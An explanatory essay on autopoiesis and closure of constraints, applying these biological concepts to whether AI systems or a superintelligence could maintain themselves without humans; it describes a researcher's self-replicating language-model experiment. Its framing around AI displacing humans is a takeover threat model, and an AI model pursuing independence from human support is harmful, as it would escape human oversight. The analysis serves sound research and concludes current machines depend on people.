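# Could AI systems become self-maintaining? Autopoiesis, allopoiesis and the dispute over superintelligence as an autonomous organism

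## What makes a system autopoietic or allopoietic

A superintelligence is an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who expect one to appear think it could eventually do without humans and might displace them. Critics reply that a machine built and repaired by others could not do this. People mine its metals, make its chips, run its power stations and replace its failed parts, so it could not last long without them. Critics express this argument with two terms from theoretical biology. They call a living cell autopoietic because it produces itself, and a computer allopoietic because it produces something else. The biologists who coined the terms defined them more strictly, in a way that leaves more room for machines than the critics' argument suggests.

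### The question behind the terms

The standard English text on autopoiesis is *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. After Maturana returned to the University of Chile's medical school in 1960, his general biology students kept asking him what living systems had when they first arose that has stayed the same in every generation since. He could not answer. He could list typical features, such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was.

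By 1969 Maturana was describing living systems as units that exist through "the basic circularity of their production of their components". Varela remarked that if this circularity was enough to characterise life, it should be possible to state it formally. Maturana thought a full description in words had to come first, and the two wrote one in 1972. It appeared in Chile as *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos* (On Machines and Living Beings), which later writers often date to 1973, and it makes up the second half of the English book. The word "autopoiesis" came out of a conversation about Don Quixote, who hesitates between *praxis* (action) and *poiesis* (creation or production). Maturana joined *poiesis* to the Greek for "self". The opposite term, "allopoiesis", uses the prefix *allo-*, meaning "other".

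Maturana and Varela thought evolutionary biology had explained the diversity of life so well that biologists had come to treat the species as the source of all biological order and individual organisms as its temporary components. They objected that a species consists of individuals, and that nothing can reproduce or evolve until an individual exists. They therefore set out to explain what makes a single organism a unit, without reference to its ancestors, its offspring or any purpose. *A Tale of Two Principles* still places their answer among the central references in research on biological organisation, alongside the work of the theoretical biologists Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman. Most biologists outside that field do not use it as their criterion of life.

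### Organisation and structure

The definition depends on distinguishing a system's organisation from its structure, two words that everyday English treats as near synonyms. The organisation is the set of relations between components that makes the system a particular kind of system. The structure consists of the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations that realise the system at a given time. Two clocks, one with brass wheels and one with nylon wheels, share an organisation but differ in structure. A system can change a great deal in structure and remain the same system as long as its organisation is preserved. If the structure no longer realises that organisation, the system ceases to exist and something else replaces it. Maturana conceded in his 1980 introduction that the older essay does not always keep the two words apart, because he and Varela were only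 beginning to see the difference when they wrote it.

A cell keeps its organisation as it replaces its molecules, and so does a server when a technician replaces a failed memory module. Whether a system is autopoietic or allopoietic depends on where the new parts come from.

### The definition, clause by clause

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components, where the components must meet two conditions. "Production" here includes transforming and destroying. The definition identifies the machine with its processes rather than its parts. In a cell, DNA takes part in specifying proteins. Proteins, many of them enzymes, take part in making more proteins, nucleic acids, fats, sugars and small molecules called metabolites. The metabolites in turn affect how fast all these reactions run. The network exists only while these processes are running,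 so a cell that has just died no longer has one, even though it may contain almost every molecule it had a minute earlier.

The first condition is that the components, by interacting, continuously regenerate the network that produced them. When an enzyme breaks down, the cell makes another, using enzymes and other molecular machinery that the same network produced. The cell takes in energy and raw material from outside and uses them to make working parts. Maturana and Varela deliberately leave energy out of the definition, reasoning that if the components can exist at all, the energy they need must be available. A cell can therefore need sugar and still be autopoietic, and by the same reasoning a server's need for electricity would not be enough to make it allopoietic.

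The second condition requires the components to make the machine a concrete unit in the space where they exist, which means the network must produce whatever separates the machine from its surroundings. Enzymes inside a cell make the fats and proteins of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. This condition excludes autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production. Such a reaction can sustain itself for some time in a flask, but it did not produce the glass that holds it together.

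The book also gives cars and crystals as examples of things that are not autopoietic. A car works through a chain of linked processes, but other processes, independent of the car's operation, produce its parts. A crystal is not autopoietic because its organisation is a spatial arrangement, the lattice. A map of a frozen cell would also show a spatial arrangement, but it would miss what makes the cell autopoietic, because the arrangement changes constantly as production continues.

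Maturana and Varela also insist that autopoiesis cannot arise by degrees. The unit exists only if the network closes on itself, and a half-autopoietic system is "intermediate only in our description". This makes the term awkward to use in the dispute over AI, because it does not measure how dependent a system is. A chain of mines, chip plants and robots that made nearly all of its own parts would still not be autopoietic, even though it might need people very little.

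### A cell and a server compared

An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. The book's example is a car. Later writers tend to prefer a car factory, which *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) describes as making cars and not more factories. The paper also classes most traditional computation as allopoietic. Maturana and Varela draw four contrasts between autopoietic and allopoietic machines, which they present as consequences of the definition, not as additional tests. A bacterium can serve as the autopoietic example, and a data-centre server running a language model, the type of AI that generates text in answer to a prompt, can serve as the allopoietic one.

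The first contrast is autonomy. An autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation. When its usual sugar runs out, a bacterium makes different enzymes and grows more slowly, but it either remains a self-producing network or dies. The server also changes when technicians fit new processors and engineers load a new version of the model. But they judge these changes by whether the server answers prompts better or more cheaply, so the changes serve a product other than the server.

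Maturana and Varela use "individuality" to mean an identity that a machine maintains through its own activity, whether or not anyone observes it. A bacterium, for example, is one bacterium even if nobody sees it. How many things the server counts as depends on the observer, because nothing in the hardware's operation determines which count is right. An accountant sees one asset with a serial number, an engineer may see eight processors, and a user may regard a thousand servers that run the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) as a single system.

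Autopoietic and allopoietic systems differ most clearly in their boundaries. The bacterium makes its own membrane, while a factory made the server's steel case. It is also unclear whether the server ends at its case, because it cannot run for long without the cooling plant. Someone has to decide whether the plant is part of the server. In the theory, an observer draws the boundary of an allopoietic machine by specifying where its inputs enter and its outputs leave. (Deciding where the boundary lies is much harder for firms and whole industries, which some readers of the theory count as autopoietic.) Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model also has a boundary, as a file on the machine that runs it, but does not build this boundary as a cell builds its membrane.

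The remaining contrast is that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. A bacterium still takes in sugar and gives off waste, but the claim is about what determines its behaviour. An outside event can disturb the bacterium, but the bacterium's own structure determines the change that follows, and that change keeps its organisation going. "Input" and "output" are terms an observer uses to describe the bacterium in its surroundings. The server's purpose, however, is to turn prompts into text, and it would be hard to say what kind of machine it is without mentioning that. Taken alone, this is the weakest of the four contrasts, because the server's circuits and weights also determine how it responds to a prompt, so it helps to distinguish the two only when combined with the contrast in autonomy.

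An observer can describe an autopoietic machine as if it were allopoietic. A brewer may treat yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, but the yeast is still autopoietic. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 2003), a glossary of the theory, quotes Varela's later remark that the two descriptions are "complementary pairs, depending on the observer's needs". Being useful to people therefore does not make a system allopoietic. The server is allopoietic because no network of its own produces its parts, and this would be true even if it had no customers.

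Hintze thinks that language models "come close" to the autopoietic definition because they write code and training data used to train and run other models. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, look at similar developments, including models with persistent memory and models that act through software tools, and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that information flows and updates recur in these systems, but that these loops do not regenerate the conditions that make them possible. Rubin and colleagues have the better case on the wording of the definition, because code and data are only some of the components, and the chips, cables and buildings that every model needs to run come from outside the system.

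### What the theory allows people to build

Maturana and Varela call living things machines to signal that no vital force is at work in an organism, that its organisation defines it, and that it is dynamic. They also hold that this organisation does not depend on the kind of component. Components need the properties that let them take part in the network, but their other properties "are irrelevant and can be any". Life on Earth uses nucleic acids and proteins, but in their view this does not rule out other chemistries.

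Nothing in the theory rules out silicon and steel, but a system's components must be able to produce its other components. The molecules of a cell assemble, react and break down in ways that machine parts do not. The definition leaves open whether a system built from machine parts could produce its own components, which is a question for engineers.

Maturana and Varela also dispute the belief that people could never make a living system. They say it assumes either that life is and always will be too complex for the human intellect, or that its principles are unknowable, and that no one has demonstrated either. They suspect the belief stems from a fear that life would lose its awe if people could design it, which they call "nonsense". They also complain that people name reproduction or evolution as the mark of life, then add a further requirement when someone builds a system with those properties.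 If their own characterisation is right, they write, living systems "could be made at will". They treat whether anyone should make one as an ethical question, and wonder whether people have already done so without noticing.

The book's boldest claim is that "a physical system if autopoietic, is living". Maturana and Varela mean this to hold anywhere in the universe and for any material. The word "physical" excludes networks that exist only in a simulation, such as the computer model that the two published with Ricardo Uribe in 1974. Many scientists would reject the equation of autopoiesis with life. Hintze counts five families of definitions of life, from thermodynamic to Darwinian, and notes that no agreed one exists. For the dispute over superintelligence, whether a system is called "alive" matters less than the fact that a set of machines that kept producing itself would, by the theory's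 own standard, no longer be allopoietic. Calling present-day computers allopoietic describes how they are organised now, although some later theorists argue on further grounds that no machine of this sort could ever be autopoietic.

Maturana and Varela used a separate word, *heteropoiesis*, for human design, in which people specify a purpose in advance and work towards it. Heteropoiesis concerns how a system came about, while allopoiesis concerns what its operation produces. A server is both designed and allopoietic. A bacterium that chemists assembled from bottled molecules would also be designed, but it would be autopoietic once it ran by itself. The fact that people designed a machine therefore does not show that it could not sustain itself.

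Rubin and colleagues count it against language models that people set their objectives. The book's 1972 essay also gives this argument no support, because it treats purposes as part of how designers and observers describe a machine, never as part of the machine's organisation. It applies this to organisms too, which it calls "purposeless systems".

### Self-organisation, self-replication and self-maintenance

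Later writers often confuse autopoiesis with neighbouring ideas, most commonly self-organisation. That word usually means that order appears without a plan or a director, as when water in a heated pan settles into a regular pattern of currents. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* treats autopoiesis as one of the roots of self-organisation, and *Embodied cognition and circular causality* describes autopoietic systems as "self-organizing systems that self-produce". Self-production is the difference, since the currents in the pan form a pattern but do not make the water. Rubin and colleagues complain that people confuse the closed organisation of living things with self-organisation, and also with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles. The term "self-organisation" also fits badly with the older vocabulary, in which a system whose organisation changes becomes, by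 definition, a different system. In AI the nearest parallel is training, during which a network's weights settle into useful patterns that nobody sets by hand, but this does not bring the network any closer to making the chips it runs on.

Maturana and Varela leave self-replication out of their definition of autopoiesis because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced. A sterile mule is therefore as autopoietic as a horse. They also distinguish copying, in which some procedure maps an object onto another medium, from self-reproduction, in which a system produces another of its kind through the same process by which it produces itself, as a dividing cell does. Only autopoietic systems can self-reproduce. By these definitions, a language model that copies its weight file to a second computer has made a copy rather than reproduced itself.

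Hintze's experiments show how far replication can go without self-production. He had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, write a 1,791-byte "genome" that serves as both a program and training data. The program builds a small language model with about 1.2 million parameters and trains it to reproduce the genome's text. An environment that Hintze calls "the box" runs the program, prompts the trained model and collects its output, which becomes the next generation's genome. Of the 20 offspring genomes he took in each of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies of the parent, and all the others contained errors that broke the program. In a longer version, padded with comments that have no effect when the program runs, one harmless error passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, so the variation was heritable. Five of nine leading models given a description of the task also wrote working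 replicators.

None of these replicators repairs anything, and the box supplies the computer, the programming language and the power. Hintze anticipates the objection that such a system depends on machines it does not make. He answers that no organism builds itself from scratch, since humans need essential amino acids from their food and a virus needs the entire metabolism of its host. This answer is fair for the Darwinian definition of life that he tests, which requires reproduction with inherited variation, but it does not apply to autopoiesis. A human body turns the amino acids into its own working parts, whereas a virus relies on its host's machinery to copy it, and Hintze's models likewise rely on machinery they do not make.

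Self-maintenance is the idea most relevant to the dispute over superintelligence. A system maintains itself if it keeps working by repairing or replacing its own parts, whether or not it also makes copies of itself. *The Origin of a Trans-Generational Organization in the Phenomenon of Biogenesis* distinguishes self-maintenance, in which the same system continues, from reproduction, which produces a second, physically distinct system. Some recent work on AI uses the term more broadly. *OpenLife* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, takes from the autopoietic tradition the idea of an agent that acts to contribute to its own continued existence. On that reading, an agent that earned the rent for its server would be maintaining itself, even though it made no part of the server.

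Whitaker explains that Varela later called a system "autonomous" if its processes depend on one another and mark it off as a unit, and reserved "autopoietic" for autonomous systems that also produce their own components. Self-maintenance in the ordinary engineering sense requires less than either autonomy or autopoiesis. A data centre whose robots swapped failed drives for spares would maintain itself for as long as the spares lasted. It would be autopoietic only if it also made the drives, the robots and the building.

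## How to test whether a system produces itself

Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific accounts of life list either the ingredients of living things or their typical characteristics. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) instead programmed the simplest system they thought would count as autopoietic and wrote a six-step procedure for recognising such a system. Philosophers of biology later developed a second test, closure of constraints, which traces what makes or repairs each working part. The two tests give the same result for cells but can give different results for machines that repair themselves.

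### The 1974 model

The model is a grid on which three kinds of particle move: substrate (the raw material), catalysts, and links (the building blocks of a membrane). *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (von Kamp, 2002) describes the rules of a later version of the program. Each position is empty or holds one particle, except that a link can also absorb a particle of substrate. Particles move by swapping places with randomly chosen neighbours. The grid wraps round at its edges, so no outer wall holds the particles together.

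Three reactions take place. In composition, a catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link and is unchanged. In bonding, neighbouring links join up. Each link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains. A chain whose ends meet encloses a patch of the grid. Von Kamp calls a closed chain of six or more links a "membrane", and a membrane with a catalyst inside a "cell". In decay, a link randomly breaks down into substrate and loses its bonds.

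Together these rules produce a crude kind of self-repair. Bonded links stay in place and block catalysts and loose links, but they let substrate through by absorbing it on one side and releasing it on the other. Substrate therefore drifts into the cell, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links accumulate inside. When a link in the membrane decays, there is a good chance that one of the many loose links nearby will drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends. The repair can fail, because the catalyst may drift out first. A cell that survives long enough replaces its membrane link by link, so its structure changes while its organisation stays the same.

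### The six-step key

The 1974 paper ends with a key like the ones naturalists use to identify plants. *Autopoiesis Checklist* (Whitaker, 2001) sets it out as a series of questions, and a "no" at any step ends the inquiry.

1. Can an observer identify the system's boundaries by interacting with it?
2. Does the system consist of components?
3. Is it a mechanistic system, meaning that relations between the components, and not just the properties of each one, account for what it does?
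4. Do the components at the boundary form that boundary through their own interactions with their neighbours? If not, the observer is drawing the boundary.
5. Do the system's components produce the boundary components, either from earlier components or from material that enters through the boundary?
6. Do they produce all the other components too, and does every component take part in producing others?

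A bacterium passes all six tests. The data-centre server from the previous section passes the first three but fails the fourth, because someone had to bolt its steel case around the processors.

Read literally, step six gives contradictory results for the model's catalyst, which no reaction in the model produces. The key appears to allow for this, since it accepts components that the system does not produce if they serve as "necessary permanent constitutive components" in producing others. But the sentence stating the negative verdict excludes any system with components that its own components did not produce.

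### Rebuilding the model

In the 1990s the engineer Barry McMullin set out to program the model again from its published description. *Computational Autopoiesis* (McMullin, 1997) reports significant discrepancies between the algorithm in the 1974 paper and the results printed with it. Varela let McMullin examine and publish some old documentation and FORTRAN IV source code. McMullin found an interaction in the code that no description of the model had mentioned.

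The missing rule, chain-based bond inhibition, prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. The inside of a cell is cramped, so loose links constantly bump into one another. Without the rule, they tend to bond among themselves, and because bonded links cannot move, none reaches a gap when the membrane breaks. McMullin and Varela (1997), in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, concluded that the rule was critical to the effect. With it, autopoietic organisation emerged spontaneously in their new version and persisted. For 23 years, anyone who followed the printed description of this standard demonstration of autopoiesis would have lacked a rule it needed, and McMullin and Varela used the episode to argue that researchers should publish complete software along with their results.

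Von Kamp, whose doctoral supervisor was McMullin, went further and argued that the entities in the original model are not autopoietic. He objected to the exception for permanent components in step six because it contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition. He extended the model with autocatalysis, flexible membranes and cell division, and judged that the entities in this version are autopoietic. He also noticed that the definition never mentions a boundary, although separate steps of the key deal with one. He thought the theory too ambiguous to be the main guide for artificial life research, and preferred to combine parts of it with other ideas, such as Kauffman's networks of molecules that catalyse one another's production.

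The missing rule, unlike von Kamp's verdict, is evidence of how demanding the concept is in practice. The original description already had a reaction for making every part of the membrane, but this was not enough because the spare parts also had to stay loose until something broke. Similarly, an automated factory could make every part it contains and still break down because the parts were in the wrong place or already in use.

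Von Kamp's verdict depends much more on how one reads the key, and a reader who accepts the exception can keep the 1974 cell as an example. The exception would do little to help machines pass the test, because it covers only permanent components, and a processor that fails after some years is not permanent.

Bich and Arnellos (2012) would make the concept stricter still. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, they argue that an autopoietic system must be intrinsically unstable, and that only components that transform one another as molecules do can form one. The links on the grid do decay, but only because a programmer wrote a rule for it. Most machine parts are durable, and a motor taken out of a robot remains a motor. Whether durability should count against a system is disputable, since the six-step key covers where components come from, not how long they last.

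### Closure of constraints

The philosopher Matteo Mossio and his colleagues accept the main idea of autopoiesis but find its account of circularity too vague. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lake water evaporates and becomes rain, but few people would say that the water cycle produces itself in the way a cell does. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, try to explain the difference by separating the material that a process uses up from the things that guide the process without being used up, a distinction they adapt from Robert Rosen.

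Suppose that a process turns A into B. A further thing, C, is a constraint on the process over a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

- C makes a difference to B over that time scale.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process, over the same time scale.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It greatly speeds up a reaction that would otherwise be too slow to matter to a cell, if it happened at all, and it has its original form again when the reaction is over. Blood vessels also meet both conditions, because they direct oxygen towards the tissues and keep their shape while it travels. The sugar that a cell burns fails the second condition, because the process uses it up.

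The time scale matters because nothing remains a constraint forever. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds to a molecule, and it eventually falls apart. Blood vessels grow and age. A server uses up electricity, while the cable that delivers it is a constraint, but the cable will also need replacing one day.

One constraint depends on another if the second guides a process that produces the features the first needs to function. Producing them includes repairing and replacing them, as well as making them the first time. For example, ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, build an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. The enzyme depends on both the ribosomes and the strand, neither of which is used up in the process. The dependence is direct if the second constraint guides the last step in producing the features.

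A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on at least one other member and also helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two separate closed sets, since it would then be two systems. A small part of a cell can serve as an illustration. If an arrow means "helps to make", and the polymerase is the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, the graph looks like this:

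- ribosome → polymerase
- messenger RNA → polymerase
- polymerase → messenger RNA
- polymerase → ribosome

Every item has at least one arrow coming in and at least one going out, and following the arrows always leads back to the start. Two more items could be added to the graph without joining the loop. A vitamin that the cell takes from its surroundings and that helps an enzyme work would have only an outgoing arrow, and an enzyme that has leaked into the surrounding water would have only an incoming one. Three of the five constraints in Montévil and Mossio's own diagram form the closed set, and the other two are outsiders of these two kinds.

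A system can therefore have closure and still depend on constraints it does not make. Montévil and Mossio say explicitly that closure always holds relative to outside conditions. Critics of superintelligence scenarios and their opponents both have reason to be careful about this, because a set of machines could have closure and still stop if people withdrew one thing it needed from outside.

The definition also limits the time scales at which the constraints in a loop can work. Tracing a simple loop from each constraint to its maker leads back to the start, so the differences between their time scales must add up to zero. Unless all the time scales are equal, some constraints must therefore work faster than their makers and others more slowly. Alkaline phosphatase is one of the slower ones, because the body makes this enzyme in less time than the enzyme takes to harden bone. A self-maintaining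 industry would need the same mixture, with robots that finish a job in minutes maintaining buildings that stand for decades.

### A flame, a cell, a robot and a chip factory

A candle flame maintains some of the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. The air current looks like a constraint, because it directs oxygen to the flame and lasts longer than the passage of any particular bit of air. But the flame also depends on a wick, which it slowly burns away and which a candle maker outside the system had to produce. Physicists call flames and similar patterns dissipative structures, because they last only while energy and matter flow through them. Mossio and Bich (2014) report in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that researchers disagree about whether such structures constrain themselves even in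 a simpler way that falls short of closure.

In a cell, the chain of dependence mostly loops back before it leaves the cell. Ribosomes make enzymes, other enzymes help make the ribosomes, and enzymes also make the membrane's fats. Mostly food and waste cross the boundary, and these are materials rather than constraints. Some algae, however, need vitamin B12 made by bacteria. The vitamin counts as a constraint because it survives the reactions it assists, so these algae depend on a constraint from outside, yet they are still considered alive.

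The robot is harder to classify. Suppose it has two arms and orders and fits its own new motors, with each arm servicing the other. Since repair counts as dependence, each arm depends on the other, and a generous reader could say that the pair has closure. A stricter reader would ask which features the motor needs to do its job. The arm puts the motor in position, but a winding machine in an outside factory made the coils that turn the joint. For those features, the chain of dependence runs outside the robot, through the motor factory to the makers of wire and magnets and eventually to mines. The six-step key leaves much less room for argument. No component of the robot produced the motor, so the robot is not autopoietic.

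Montévil and Mossio did not write their definition with such robots in mind. Mossio and Bich exclude artefacts on the ground that, unlike organisms, they maintain none of the constraints that make their activity possible. That is true of a knife or an ordinary computer, but not quite true of a machine that changes its own motors.

A chip factory uses the kind of product it makes, because chips control its equipment. Its central machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Over the time it takes to print a wafer, such a machine meets both conditions for a constraint. Over months or years, its parts wear out, and technicians replace them with parts from suppliers. The chain leads outside the factory at the first spare part. It also leads outside at the technicians, who keep the factory running but are not produced by it. In the graph, they are in the same position as the vitamin.

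The chain partly loops back to the factory, since the suppliers' machines also run on chips, some of which may come from that same factory. Whether this wider loop has closure depends on what counts as "direct" dependence. Montévil and Mossio discuss a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The members keep one another alive, but other processes come between hunting and maintaining anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. They treat this as a looser arrangement than an organism. Trade between a chip factory and its suppliers looks much the same.

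### Does the test let in too much?

Closure of constraints began as part of a theory of biological function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions as causal relations that are subject to closure in living systems. On this view, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this type are too liberal. If gas leaks from a pipe in a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it, the leak contributes to its own persistence, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Similarly, in panic disorder, each attack makes a person more anxious, which makes another attack more likely. The attacks help to keep the disorder going, but most people would call that a malfunction.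 Garson examines three replies from defenders and argues that all of them fail.

The 2015 definition handles these two cases fairly well. The gas did not make the pipe or the hole in it, and only stops other people from interfering. Panic attacks occur within a person, and Montévil and Mossio do not attribute closure to a part of a larger closed system. By the same rule, they say that the heart and lungs, which depend on each other, have closure only as parts of the whole body. Mossio and Bich give a similar answer for the water cycle. A river may reshape its bed, but the slope that guides the water was there anyway, and the cycle would continue without this reshaping. They also point out that the main rival theory, which explains purpose through natural selection, has its own problem of including too much, since some crystals may reproduce with inherited variation.

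A candle is among the harder cases for the definition. The rising air cools the rim, so the edge stays solid and forms a cup that holds the melted wax. The cup helps feed the flame, and the flame drives the air, so the cup and the air current are two constraints that help maintain each other. The requirement of direct dependence again excludes them, because the wax has to climb the wick and burn before it affects the air. Montévil and Mossio admit that they don't justify this requirement theoretically, and only suggest that looser dependence could hardly sustain anything as complex as an organism. Garson's objection therefore still has some force. The same requirement decides whether a network of factories could count as closed, so anyone who uses closure to settle the argument about AI relies on an assumption whose justification Montévil and Mossio left for later work.

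Another defence treats closure as a tool for building scientific models, and judges it by whether it helps biologists study, say, the growth of mammary tissue. A model can still be useful if it also fits a few odd cases. This is reasonable for biology, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular set of machines maintains itself.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

The 1974 model is hard to reconcile with Maturana and Varela's view that autopoiesis does not come in degrees. When a link in the membrane decays, the cell has no complete boundary until another link replaces it. Von Kamp asks whether the cell is an autopoietic entity during that time, and notes that McMullin had raised the same difficulty without resolving it. If it is not, the cell stops existing at every break and starts existing again at every repair. It seems more sensible to judge the system over a period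 that includes both the break and the repair, as Montévil and Mossio do when they treat closure as a property of a period of time, not of an instant.

Research on the origin of life gives another reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between systems that produce themselves and systems that don't. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) studies simple compartments that could have come before the first cells. Some of these would have enclosed chemical reactions without being able to make their own membranes. Shirt-Ediss regards them as intermediate steps towards full self-production, and notes that no definition separating living from non-living systems is universally accepted. However, a step towards self-production need not be a partial case of it. Maturana and Varela could accept the whole sequence and still insist that only its last stages are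 autopoietic.

Montévil and Mossio normally treat whether a set of constraints has closure as a yes-or-no question about the shape of a graph. But two organisms in a close symbiosis may depend on each other directly, and then only the pair would have closure, not either organism by itself. To avoid this result, they propose measuring a "tendency to closure", which is a matter of degree. An observer starts with a small volume of space, enlarges it step by step, and counts the additional dependencies each step takes in. The count rises as the volume fills one cell, peaks when it includes the whole cell, falls sharply outside it, and rises again at the next cell. They conjecture that a free-living single-celled organism would score higher than one cell of an animal, and that a film of bacteria would score lower than a single bacterium. The only worked case in the paper is a toy example with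 two simplified cells.

For machines, both answers are useful, but for different purposes. A count of dependencies, such as the share of its own parts that a factory can make, measures how far an industry has come towards producing itself, but not how long it would last without help. A system that made all but one of its parts would score very well, yet it would stop when its last spare of the missing part wore out. That would happen soon if the part were a bearing that fails every month, but the system could run for a century if the part were a dam that lasts that long.

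## Where the boundary of the system is drawn

Both tests concern what a system makes for itself, so the result depends on what an observer counts as part of the system. A server makes none of its own parts, but a system that also includes the factories that supply it and the people who run them makes many of its own. Several writers have concluded that technology already produces itself and looks allopoietic only to people who examine one machine at a time.

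Maturana and Varela give some support to drawing the boundary more widely. When the effects of a machine's output return to it through the environment, they write, an observer is describing a larger machine that includes the environment. But they hold that an autopoietic system makes its own boundary, so an observer can't put it wherever is convenient, and one who draws a different boundary is studying something else.

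### From the weights to the company

The smallest candidate for the system is a model's file of weights. Running the model produces text but doesn't change the weights. A chip does the arithmetic, training software set the weights, and people wrote much of the training text.

Adding the software makes the unit more interesting, because programs help build other programs. In *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) note that computing as a whole can look like a system that reproduces itself if one places people outside the boundary, but that from another perspective human developers produce the software. Language models now write code too, so the loop of programs building programs needs developers less than it did. But the loop contains only code. A compiler, which turns written code into machine instructions, can produce another compiler but not a processor.

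A data centre maintains some of the conditions it needs. Its cooling plant stops the processors from overheating, its batteries keep it running during short power cuts, and its software moves work away from failed machines. But the processors, batteries and cooling plant all come from outside, and the electricity usually does too. Zönnchen and colleagues classify both a data centre and a running neural network as allopoietic because others construct them, they rely on external inputs and they cannot reproduce their own components. Reliance on external inputs is a poor reason, since every living cell also relies on them, but the other two reasons are enough to justify the classification.

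An AI company produces the weights, the training code and some of the training data, but it buys its chips and power. It also plans, notices faults and corrects them, so it looks much more like an organism than a data centre does. Most of this ability comes from its staff, whom the company recruits and trains but whom families and schools produced. When an engineer leaves, the company hires a replacement, whereas a cell makes its own replacement enzymes. Whether this difference matters depends on whether people are components of a company, and Maturana and Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, could not agree about that.

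### Living parts of larger wholes

Maturana and Varela accepted that autopoietic systems can nest. Cells that live together can come to depend on one another so closely that each cell's surroundings consist largely of the others. If the whole they form also produces the components that define it, it is a second-order autopoietic system. Each cell in it still produces itself, but only in ways that keep the larger system going. Their example is a multicellular organism, and they suspect that the complex cells of animals and plants may be another. The heading of this part of their essay also mentions third-order systems, but the text never describes one.

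An autopoietic unit can also serve as an allopoietic component of a larger system, as yeast does in a brewery. This is possible when the outside events that affect the unit are regular enough, as when a farmer feeds and milks a cow on a schedule.

Maturana and Varela warn that an observer can easily mistake the autopoiesis of a group's members for autopoiesis of the group. A flock of geese can last for decades, replace its losses and move away from danger, but it lasts because each goose feeds itself and breeds. If the flock is defined by which geese fly together, the relations that define it don't produce any geese, so the flock itself isn't autopoietic.

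### The dispute over social systems

The 1972 essay raises the question of whether human societies are biological systems but postpones the discussion because its authors disagreed. Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who wrote a preface to the essay, was sure that firms and even whole countries were autopoietic.

Varela came to regard calling a firm autopoietic as a category mistake. *Autopoietic Theory and Social Systems*, a survey of the dispute on the Chinese public-law website 公法评论, quotes his remark that it "seems very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. In his view, a firm is held together by something closer to instructions and agreements. A firm also has no physical boundary like a membrane. He left open whether a firm might still be autonomous, which in his later usage requires less than autopoiesis.

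In his own answer, given in the 1980 introduction, Maturana proposed that a society is a group of living systems that interact as they produce themselves, and so form the surroundings in which each of them does so. The members' lives are therefore essential to the society. If a person takes part in some other way, the society is using that person, who is not a member. Maturana calls this social abuse if the person cannot leave without risking death. By this definition, a network of AI agents exchanging messages would not be a society, however elaborate it became, because none of the agents produces itself.

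The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem of who makes the people by treating them as part of the system's environment, not as its components. In his theory, a social system consists of communications. Each one combines some information, the act of uttering it and someone's understanding (or misunderstanding) of it. A communication is over as soon as it happens, so the system lasts only if further communications follow, and these refer back to earlier ones. In a company, the communications that matter most are decisions. A decision to build a data centre leads to decisions about sites, loans and contracts, and these can continue after everyone who made the first decision has left.

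Luhmann didn't think that a company or an economy could do without people. *Extracts from Luhmann*, by pqnelson, reproduces passages in which he says that no system controls all the causes of its own production, "unless it be God", but that an organisation needs some of them at its disposal, such as members who are bound by instructions. He also compares social systems with the brain, which is closed in the sense that only its own operations can connect with one another, yet relies on a constant supply of blood. Closure of this kind doesn't determine how long a system would last if its supplies stopped, so showing that a network of AI agents was autopoietic in Luhmann's sense wouldn't show that it could outlive people, even by a day.

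According to the 公法评论 survey, Luhmann never fully defined the space in which communications exist, and he left observers out when he applied a theory that begins with one. The survey finds his approach most persuasive for law, where rulings cite other rulings in a fairly self-contained network. Another German sociologist, Peter Hejl, objected that social systems do not directly produce the people who make them up, and that these people belong to several systems at once and can leave. Hejl's objection is the most relevant to AI, because the people who can leave an AI company include those who keep its machines running.

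Zönnchen and colleagues discuss three attempts by Luhmann's readers to extend his approach to technology. Reichel (2011) treats technology as a closed system that continually sorts operations into those that work and those that fail. Watson and Romic (2024) build on this by describing ChatGPT as an autopoietic part of that system, while Lovasz (2024) argues more cautiously that advanced technology is approaching a kind of partial autonomy. Zönnchen and colleagues find the word "autopoiesis" more metaphorical than systematic in all three, because none explains how technology could apply the distinction between itself and its environment to itself. They set this demanding standard for systems that deal in meaning, but accept that an immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so. A simpler objection is that sorting devices into those that work and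 those that fail does not produce any devices.

### The production stack and the whole economy

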